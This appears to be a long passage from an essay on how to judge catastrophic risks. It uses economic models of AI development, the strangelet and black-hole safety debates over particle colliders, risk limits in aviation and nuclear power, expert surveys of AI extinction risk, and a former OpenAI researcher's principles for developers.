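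Much of this depends on nobody being able to recall the virus. If doctors had a drug that could stop the deadly form after 5 million deaths, the expected total for the full version would drop to 5,000, against 200,500 for the limited one. Cost-benefit analysis would then favour the full version too. The economist Joshua Gans reaches a similar conclusion about AI in work summarised in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*. Some harms, such as lost jobs, are hard to assess without releasing the technology, so slowing down makes little sense if society can reverse the release. If it can't, people may learn about the harms too late to act on them.

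The option to wait can also change which choice is best. Suppose there is no such drug, and that the 1 in 1,000 is the chance that the full version has a hidden flaw. The laboratory could hold back both versions for a year of tests, then release the full version if it passes and abandon the project if it fails. With a perfect test, the expected total is about 202,000 deaths, nearly all from the disease during the year of testing. That is fewer than if the laboratory released the limited version immediately. But if the test caught only 90% of flaws, waiting would only just match immediate release, and if testing took two years, even a perfect test would not justify the wait.

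A perfect test would also satisfy maximin, since the worst case would be a failed test and 2 million deaths from the disease, the same as releasing nothing. But if the test missed even one flaw in a million, the worst case would again be 500 million deaths, and the laboratory would have to release nothing. The main weakness of maximin is that developers get no credit for making a disaster less likely unless they make it impossible.

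The laboratory can also introduce a technology to a limited number of people first. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually when it can learn about the dangers along the way. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A spreading virus leaves little room for gradual adoption, because its makers cannot control how far it goes.

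Suppose the only danger from the limited version is a one-in-a-million chance that it kills everyone. That comes to 8,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today, far fewer than the 1.8 million lives it would save. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, does the same calculation for the release of an AI model, then repeats it with future people included. Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, which makes the expected loss 10 billion lives. Counting future people, a cost-benefit analyst would reject the virus, as Jonas would.

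Rees, borrowing a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit, asks how much worse it would be to kill all of humanity than to kill 90%. It would be slightly worse if we count only the dead, but incomparably worse if we also count everyone who would then never be born. Whether to count those people is an ethical question. Häggström has sympathy for counting them but thinks it unnecessary, since a threat to everyone now alive is reason enough to act. He is also wary of arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number, because they can make almost anything look forbidden.

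Societies may in practice neglect the future most when it is in most danger. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that when the risk of extinction is higher, people discount the future more because they are less sure there will be one, which weakens their incentive to reduce the risk.

### What AI's benefits are worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), an economics paper, makes the same comparison for AI. It imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life for an average American at roughly $250,000, about 6 times a year's consumption of roughly $40,000. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should carry on. If the yearly risk were 2%, the loss would be 12% and society should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures, but the example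 shows how much the decision depends on the yearly risk, which nobody knows.

How long society should carry on depends on how much people enjoy extra consumption once they are rich. A year of life becomes worth more as consumption grows, and the gamble is no longer worthwhile once that value reaches 10. If each doubling of consumption brings the same satisfaction, this takes 40 years, by which time people would consume 55 times as much but would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that satisfaction levels off faster. Under one common version of that assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

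Jones also considers a single risk that society takes when it adopts AI. If satisfaction levels off as consumption rises, 10% annual growth justifies a risk of at most 4.9%, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. But if AI also halved death rates, so that people lived 200 years instead of 100, the limit with 10% growth would rise to 29%. This is because longer life directly offsets a risk of death, while extra consumption matters less and less to people who already have plenty.

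Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the case of infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if people live no longer than before, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves death rates, because future generations would also live longer. Jones concedes that the models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree. People who consider the chance of extinction worse should want lower limits on risk than the models give.

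These models leave out the possibility of paying to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. In a third of the simulations, the best level is zero, mostly because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Still, the average is high enough to support heavy spending on AI safety, even for someone who doesn't want to stop AI.

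### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) accepts much larger risks. He had argued for years that preventing extinction matters mainly because of the vast number of people who could live in the future, but here he considers only people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to having risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically.

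Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would permanently give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, raising their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. This limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

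The choice is also about when to launch. While people wait, about 2.5% of them die each year, but safety research reduces the danger from AI. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*),

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate before launch, *m₁* the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which research shrinks the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives an immediate launch, because waiting achieves too little. If it removes 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years, and the risk at launch is 19%. If it removes half each year, four years are enough to bring the risk down to about 3%.

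Bostrom expects research to go fastest once a finished system exists for researchers to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment, for months or perhaps a few years. If tests are informative, the developer should let the results decide when to launch, going sooner if the system passes and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret programmes or become a permanent ban.

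This all depends on how much safety research can achieve in the time available, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk from AI and to delay its development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. The model's numbers are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if development goes at full speed. In the model, the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as those judgments imply.

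Gan describes a schedule that could keep both. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development plan, which now takes a smaller share because its total computing power has grown. Even if research is only just productive enough for this to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. But if losing control meant extinction, 8% would still be more than the acceptable risk for growth alone in Jones's models when satisfaction levels off as people get richer.

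Bostrom says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not support any particular policy by itself. In a note to the online version, he adds that he had planned a separate analysis from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but that it "might never get done". In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström replies that Bostrom is responsible for which analysis he chose to publish. The objection is fair, because the missing analysis could reverse the result, and a company that wants to hurry can quote the published one.

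The surgery comparison also blurs Jonas's distinction between the death of individuals and the end of humanity. Bostrom presents superintelligence as an escape from death, which sounds like the supreme evil that could justify a desperate gamble. But without superintelligence, people would still die individually while humanity carried on. If the operation failed, it would kill the patient and also prevent future generations from existing.

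### Who may accept the risk?

A surgeon normally needs the patient's permission, but Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. It does recognise that people's interests differ. The old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch than the young and healthy, who can wait for a safer one. A developer may want to launch sooner than either group. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

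Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers for permission to jump a drawbridge as it opens. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. AI offers a far larger benefit, but AI companies have asked almost nobody for permission. Häggström thinks the companies should have to show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they release it.

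Häggström does not think everyone on Earth should have a veto, because one refusal could then stop any large project, including most of the technology that has made people richer. But without a veto, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has pointed out, individuals cannot opt out, so it is misleading to call the arrangement informed consent. Häggström instead proposes collective consent, through elections in which well-informed voters treat AI risk as a central issue. In *Full speed ahead!* he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

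No institution exists that could let everyone exposed to a catastrophic risk vote on it, and majority support might not be enough. A majority of patients on a ward cannot consent to an operation on behalf of one who refuses it. But someone with a fatal disease has not consented to a ban on a technology that might have cured it, either. Whether the person exposed to the risk and the person denied the cure are equally wronged depends on whether exposing someone to death is worse than failing to save them, which philosophers still dispute. Future people can't vote on either choice. Precaution, cost-benefit analysis and freedom to innovate each offer a way to decide which risks are worth taking, but none of them settles whether anyone may impose such a risk on a person who refuses it.

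## How small must the risk be, and can anyone know that it is?

Nobody can ask everyone on Earth for permission, so the people running a dangerous project have usually decided for themselves what chance of disaster is acceptable. They seldom name a figure, though Arthur Compton, a physicist who oversaw part of the American atomic bomb project, is said to have done so.

### Three in a million

The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere began in 1942, when Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether the explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. The idea alarmed Robert Oppenheimer enough that he took it to his superior, Arthur Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, Compton would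 have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". The chance was slightly less, so the work continued. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Compton's limit comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths (the probability of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill).

Hans Bethe, who did the first calculations, rejected the figure. Bethe (1946) called public concern about a runaway reaction "very well taken", but in the 1970s he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". According to Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he also thought that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he gave a different explanation, telling the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off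 the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent (2002) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Compton seems never to have corrected Buck's article.

The technical work supports Bethe. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller showed that a burning patch of air would lose energy faster than its reactions could supply it. But they allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they recommended further research. Physicists can be right that something is impossible without being able to estimate the chance that they are wrong. The report contains no probability estimate, and Kent cannot see how anyone could have got one from its analysis.

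### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine for smashing gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek in *Scientific American* led to many press stories about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter rich in particles called strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract ordinary nuclei, which are positive, and might absorb them until it had consumed the planet. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to investigate, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts.

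The panel's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, their most stable form would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Experts thought each condition unlikely. Since theory alone could not settle everything about strange matter, physicists also looked for evidence from similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

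This comparison is incomplete because a cosmic ray usually hits a stationary target, so whatever it makes flies off at almost the speed of light and would probably break up in the next collision. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered the rare cases in which two cosmic rays meet head-on in space. Any slow strangelets would drift in the gas that later forms stars, and a contaminated star would eventually explode much like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and they would have noticed if strangelets had raised the rate by half. Dar and colleagues therefore calculated that fewer than one gold collision in 10^19 could produce a dangerous strangelet. The collider would make 2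 × 10^10 collisions a year, so the chance of disaster was at most 2 in a billion a year, or 2 in 100 million over the planned ten years.

Dar and colleagues called this "a safe and stringent upper bound" and concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But 500 million years is how long it takes a risk of 2 in a billion a year to add up to one expected disaster. If the true risk were as high as the bound, the Earth would have only a 37% chance of lasting that long.

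The panel's first draft was even more careless. According to Kent, one of its bounds allowed a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying the Earth, and the panel described this as "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel withdrew the remark and tightened its bounds tenfold. In the revised report, Jaffe and colleagues decline to say how large a risk is acceptable and rest their case on physical theory. They also concede that one can evade every bound drawn from cosmic rays by assuming that strangelets have odd enough properties. Kent understood that the American government had approved the collider on the basis of the first draft, and he knew of no attempt to seek its approval again. In October 2002 the laboratory's website still directed readers to that draft.

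### Kent's arithmetic

A risk bound is an upper limit on a probability, and the true probability may be far lower. Kent accepts that the risk at Brookhaven was exactly zero if current physics is correct. But the physicists had also offered their bounds as sufficient reassurance on their own, so he asked whether people should go ahead if the true risk were as high as the bound. With 6 billion people alive at the time, the calculation is

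2 × 10^-8 × 6 × 10^9 = 120 expected deaths.

A 2 in 100 million chance of catastrophe amounts to 120 expected deaths, though it sounds negligible because it is about the same as an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. Kent thinks no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. On the principle behind fire insurance, a gamble with the same average loss is at least as bad as the certain loss, so people should not accept the gamble either. The 1 in 5,000 bound amounts to 1.2 million expected deaths.

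Anyone who calls a probability small enough must be comparing it with something, and the obvious choice is the size of the possible loss. Alvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. He was partly right, because the result is only an upper limit on expected deaths but sounds like a forecast.

Kent then worked out what limit would match existing safety rules. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million. The rule protected the people most exposed, and a typical accident of the kind it covered would kill fewer than ten. Kent took five deaths as his example. If one in a million is the most that society accepts for 5 deaths, the matching limit for 6 billion is

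10^-6 × 5 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^-15 a year.

That is one in a million billion, about two million times stricter than the bound from Dar and colleagues. Kent also made a rough calculation that includes future people. If 10 billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, a catastrophe could cost 10^17 future lives. The limit would fall to about 10^-22 a year.

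The figure of 120 deaths is more solid than the limit of 10^-15, which takes its strictness from one British rule about waste. A limit based on road traffic, which kills more than a million people a year, would have been much looser, although drivers benefit from the roads and mostly choose to use them.

### Objections and the asteroid test

Some physicists objected that Kent counted the possible harm from the experiment and ignored its value. He thinks this is only partly fair. People who would refuse to let the collider kill 120 people already know what the collider is for, so that comparison includes the benefits. The objection is stronger against the limit of 10^-15. But a laboratory that appealed to benefits would have to admit that the risk might not be negligible, and Brookhaven's defenders had told the public that the risk was negligible.

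Others thought such strict limits would halt science and much else. Kent replied that nobody had seriously tried to meet them. Brookhaven could have done more theoretical work and run cautious preliminary experiments before using the machine at full power. If scientists still could not get the bound on the risk low enough, he thought they might have to postpone or abandon the experiment.

Policymakers at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, discussed a more permissive standard called the asteroid test. Under it, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity. Allowing for some doubt that it would, the natural risk is around one in a billion a year.

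Kent sees no reason why one danger should excuse another. Almost everyone now alive will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that these were a small share of all deaths. Asteroids are also a poor baseline because governments may be able to deflect them. In any case, Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 in a billion a year narrowly fails the test.

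Rees begins with nuclear power, where designers have to convince regulators that the chance of a meltdown is below one in a million a year. If an experiment threatened the entire Earth, he thinks the public might properly demand odds of a billion, or even a trillion, to one. A billion-to-one limit is a thousand times stricter than the limit for meltdowns, which is modest when extinction would kill far more than a thousand times as many people. The table compares these figures for a population of 8 billion, treating Rees's odds as yearly.

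| Limit or bound | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million, once | 24,000 |
| Bound from Dar and colleagues | 2 in 100 million over ten years | 160 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion a year | 8 a year |
| Strictest odds in Rees | 1 in a trillion a year | Fewer than 1 a century |
| Kent, from radiation rules | 10^-15 a year | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 years |

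Rees doubts that a scientist could honestly promise such odds. He writes that if a congressional committee asked him whether the chance that he was wrong was less than one in a billion, he would "feel uncomfortable saying yes".

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why he should be uncomfortable. When a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The public needs to know the chance overall. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Since A is either true or false, the total chance is

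P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the chance of X if A is true, this gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, but one argument in a thousand of this apparent quality has a serious flaw. Suppose also that if this argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then

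P(X) = (10^-9 × 0.999) + (10^-3 × 10^-3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation would barely help, because the total would still be about one in a million even if the report's figure fell from one in a billion to one in a trillion. A separate argument for safety would help much more. If it also had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both arguments were flawed would be one in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case were still one in a thousand, flaws would add only one in a billion to the total. But unrelated arguments are hard to find. Kent notes that the cosmic-ray bounds depend partly on the same theory they are supposed to support.

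A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Physics papers may have fewer errors, but Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their bound, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step adds up to about a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

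Experts can make such mistakes even when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes a smaller example from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A magnet exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers had missed a simple balance of forces, and the error went unnoticed in four engineering reviews.

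Extra uncertainty could just as well mean that the true risk is lower when a report's figure is moderate, but when the figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues also apply this reasoning to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the remaining 10% chance that it is right raises the estimate in the example from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

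P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, is the hardest quantity to judge. A flaw in a proof of safety does not make the technology itself dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues say that the odd assumptions under which the cosmic-ray bounds would fail would not make the collider more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. Kent, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, likewise says that the possible flaws he found in the bounds do not affect the theoretical arguments.

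Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, either. Ord and colleagues answer that it has no plausible way of doing so, and that refusing to drop the pencil therefore seems just as likely to cause the disaster. Physicists did have a theoretical mechanism for a disaster involving strangelets, which is why they wrote safety reports about them. If those reports were wrong, the chance of disaster might still be very close to zero, or as high as one in a thousand. The two sides disagree mainly about this number, and neither has a good way to measure it.

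### The Large Hadron Collider

Johnson traces how CERN's case for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider changed several times before the machine started in 2008. During the Brookhaven dispute, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the machine CERN was building might make one. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, an effect that most physicists expect but nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory cast doubt on the effect, and CERN commissioned more work.

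In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) still expected black holes to evaporate, but their safety argument no longer relied on it. If black holes were stable and electrically charged, billions of those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect. If they were stable and neutral, their growth would depend on how many dimensions space has. In some cases they would take billions of years to harm the Earth, and in the others those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs, which astronomers can still see. Ellis and colleagues also calculated that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth alone had equalled about 100,000 full programmes of the collider. They found "no basis for any conceivable threat".

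Ord and colleagues praise this layered approach, because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. They still thought it fell short. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million, and so would the part that comes from a flawed argument:

P(X|not A)P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10^-7.

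If only one such argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. If society would tolerate only one expected death, that chance must be below 1.5 in a million. Ord and colleagues thought that nobody had justified even the 0.15% figure, and they wanted people from outside theoretical physics to join the assessment.

Physicists can offer part of the missing justification. Under Einstein's ordinary theory of gravity, the collider cannot make black holes. A disaster would therefore require a speculative theory to be true and several well-tested principles to fail in the specific way that would allow it. This is a good reason to think the chance of disaster is tiny even if the report contains a mistake, but it is hard to say whether that chance is one in a million or one in a trillion.

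### What survival can prove

The Brookhaven collider ran from the summer of 2000 until 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). The Large Hadron Collider has collided particles, with long breaks, since 2009. The Earth's survival seems like strong evidence that both machines were safe.

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a collider had destroyed the planet, nobody would be left to notice, so all observers find that their planet has survived, however common such disasters are. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, apply this reasoning to the Earth's whole history. Disasters might sterilise a typical region of space every 10,000 years, and the Earth might have been very lucky. Ord and colleagues point out that Brookhaven's collider had been running for five years before anyone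 noticed that its safety case didn't account for this effect.

The survival of other planets and old stars is better evidence than Earth's own survival, because people would still be alive to see that those had been destroyed. It helps to rule out frequent disasters from black holes and strangelets, but it cannot rule out vacuum decay, because a bubble of decayed vacuum moving at the speed of light would arrive without warning.

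For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom estimate the risk from when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their part of the universe was destroyed. The Earth formed relatively late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculate, with 99.9% confidence, that a disaster strikes a given place less than about once in a billion years. They then assume that natural collisions are at least a thousand times more likely to set one off than colliders are, which puts the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year, a level they call "reassuringly small".

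Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the correction itself contains a fundamental error. If disasters strike at a constant rate, a late planet has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as an early one. We then cannot infer that rate from the Earth's age, unless the disaster would also have prevented the planet from forming. The objection is sound for asteroids and strangelets. It is much weaker for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region whether or not it contained planets yet, and Tegmark and Bostrom most needed their argument for vacuum decay. Kent also says that, on cautious assumptions, the factor of a thousand could be as low as ten. The exchange illustrates why nobody should treat the chance of a flawed argument as negligible.

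Reactor accidents, plane crashes and most laboratory leaks, by contrast, leave people alive to count them, which is one reason some industries can work with numerical limits on risk.

### Numbers for aircraft, thresholds for AI

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, an annual risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Operators must reduce risks between these two levels as far as is reasonably practicable.

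The aviation limit sounds as extreme as Rees's odds, but engineers can do far more to support it. They can test parts until they break, work out how often a system and its backup would fail together, and compare the answer with experience. If airliners flew 100 million hours in a year, the limit would allow one such failure every ten years. A badly mistaken estimate would soon show up in the accident record, and investigators could learn what had gone wrong.

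AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their systems would become intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). An ability is easier to test than a probability of harm, but it is an imperfect substitute. The danger from a model that can guide a novice through making a virus also depends on how many people want to make one and whether suppliers will sell the materials to anybody, which testing the model alone can't show.

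Raman and colleagues also see why companies avoid probabilities. For a new and rare kind of catastrophe, estimates depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range when a regulator wants a clear cutoff. A company can allow for this uncertainty by setting its threshold well short of the danger point. The European Union's code of practice for AI calls for such a safety margin, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies often leave it out.

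Many developers also assess marginal risk, meaning how much a new model adds to the existing danger. This can hide a steady increase if the baseline rises with each release. Suppose each new model raises the risk by 10% compared with the best model already on the market, and every company considers 10% acceptable. After ten such releases, the total risk is 2.6 times what it was, although no company has broken its own rule.

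The formula from Ord and colleagues is more troubling for AI than for colliders. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's safety argument has a 1% chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, there is a 1% chance of a disaster that kills everyone. The risk is then at least 1 in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths, however small the figure in the company's report. A physicist could defend a much lower risk for colliders because well-tested theory suggests that they are harmless even if a particular report is wrong. AI developers have no comparable theory for systems more capable than any they have studied.

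### What the experts' estimates imply

Because there is no accident record, researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The answers were not very consistent. The median was 10% when the question mentioned only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, even though this is just one way AI could cause such an outcome.

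*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a forecasting tournament held in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates did not converge. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten.

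These are opinions about events with no precedent, and people who forecast next year's elections well may not forecast the year 2100 well. The opinions were also given before AI systems began proving famous theorems. But an expert who gives an overall probability can at least allow for the chance of being wrong, which cannot be fully included in a calculation inside a safety report.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the limit. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600. Even the lower figure is some 50,000 times the asteroid test's limit. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, these figures are also each person's yearly risk of death. The experts' figure is nearly four times the level that British regulators consider unacceptable for a nuclear plant. The superforecasters' figure is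 about half that level, which would still oblige an operator to keep reducing the risk.

Under a much looser limit, a company could pass or fail depending on which expert it chose to believe. In one version of Jones's economic model of AI, for example, the highest acceptable one-off risk is 4.9%. The median researcher's estimate of 5% is almost exactly at that limit, the superforecasters' estimate is far below it, and Ord's is well above it.

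All these estimates are for AI as a whole, while each company decides about its own systems. If society would accept a total risk of one in a million a year and ten companies were building such systems, each could add only about one in ten million a year. A company that sets its limit alone has no reason to account for the risk the other nine add.

### Who should set the limit?

The US Federal Aviation Administration decides how often a catastrophic aircraft failure may happen. Frontier AI companies mostly choose their own thresholds, which is closer to what happened at Los Alamos and Brookhaven. Compton apparently chose his own limit. At Brookhaven, the director picked the panel, and critics quoted in *What are the chances that a particle collider's strangelets will destroy the Earth?* (Zyga, 2014) said that all its members either planned to join the experiments or had a deep interest in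 the data.

CERN had a similar problem, because four of the five people who wrote its 2008 review worked in its own theory division. Johnson recounts that in 2010 John Ellis, one of the four, called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". Ellis meant that the cosmic-ray argument settled the matter every time, and he accepted that CERN should have to demonstrate this. But reviewers who are already sure of the answer are less likely to find a mistake that everyone else has missed.

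Independent experts may be hard to find. CERN has said that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and Johnson describes the other half as an extended network of friends and acquaintances. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk and another look for flaws in the assessment. That could work even if the teams know each other, as long as the second team earns credit for the flaws it finds.

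Setting the limit does not require a physicist or an AI researcher. Kent wanted society to agree on a standard for acceptable risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and wanted people with no stake in the experiment to debate whether it met that standard. The order matters because a laboratory that sees its risk estimate first can always find a standard that it passes. Raman and colleagues also want many groups, not just AI companies, to take part in setting thresholds. When a danger crosses borders, these groups should include other countries. At Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they intended to define thresholds for frontier AI.

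Somebody must also reopen the assessment when the technology changes. By 2014 Brookhaven was preparing to run its collider at 18 times the collision rate it was designed for, and for some weeks at far lower energies than originally planned. The 1999 panel had suggested that collisions at considerably lower energies would be the most dangerous. Johnson and a fellow law professor, Michael Baram, asked for a new, independent review. They said that the collider's safety case was out of date, not that the machine was too dangerous to run. An AI safety case can go out of date much faster, because companies release new models every few months.

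A public body that applied Rees's odds to frontier AI today would in effect ban it, because no company could show that it met them. If the body instead set the limit at 1%, it would accept up to 80 million expected deaths. Either choice would be hard to defend in public, which may help explain why governments have mostly left companies to set their own thresholds.

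## Which principles for developers have been written down?

Regulators, scientists and companies have written principles for developers in nuclear power, geoengineering, biology and AI. Developers can follow these even where no public body has set a limit on risk. The principles have similar wording but differ greatly in what they would forbid.

### Eight principles from a former OpenAI researcher

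William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on teams preparing for the company to build AI smarter than most people. He resigned in February 2024 and published *Principles for the AGI Race* that August. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which he describes as AI that can do most things a human can.

While at OpenAI, Saunders sometimes imagined himself as a physicist in the 1940s who joins the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler and then watches the destruction of Hiroshima. There were plausible arguments at the time that building the bomb, and then using it, would prevent something worse. He therefore distrusts case-by-case judgments about the greater good. People inside a project may be biased or misinformed, and their superiors may deceive them, so he looks for rules that limit the damage when they are wrong. He lists eight:

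1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority for your decisions that circumstances allow.
2. Do not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. When racing, have an exit strategy.
4. Keep accurate intelligence about the race at all times.
5. Work out how bad it would be for your opponent to win, and balance this against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try alternatives to racing.
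7. Give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

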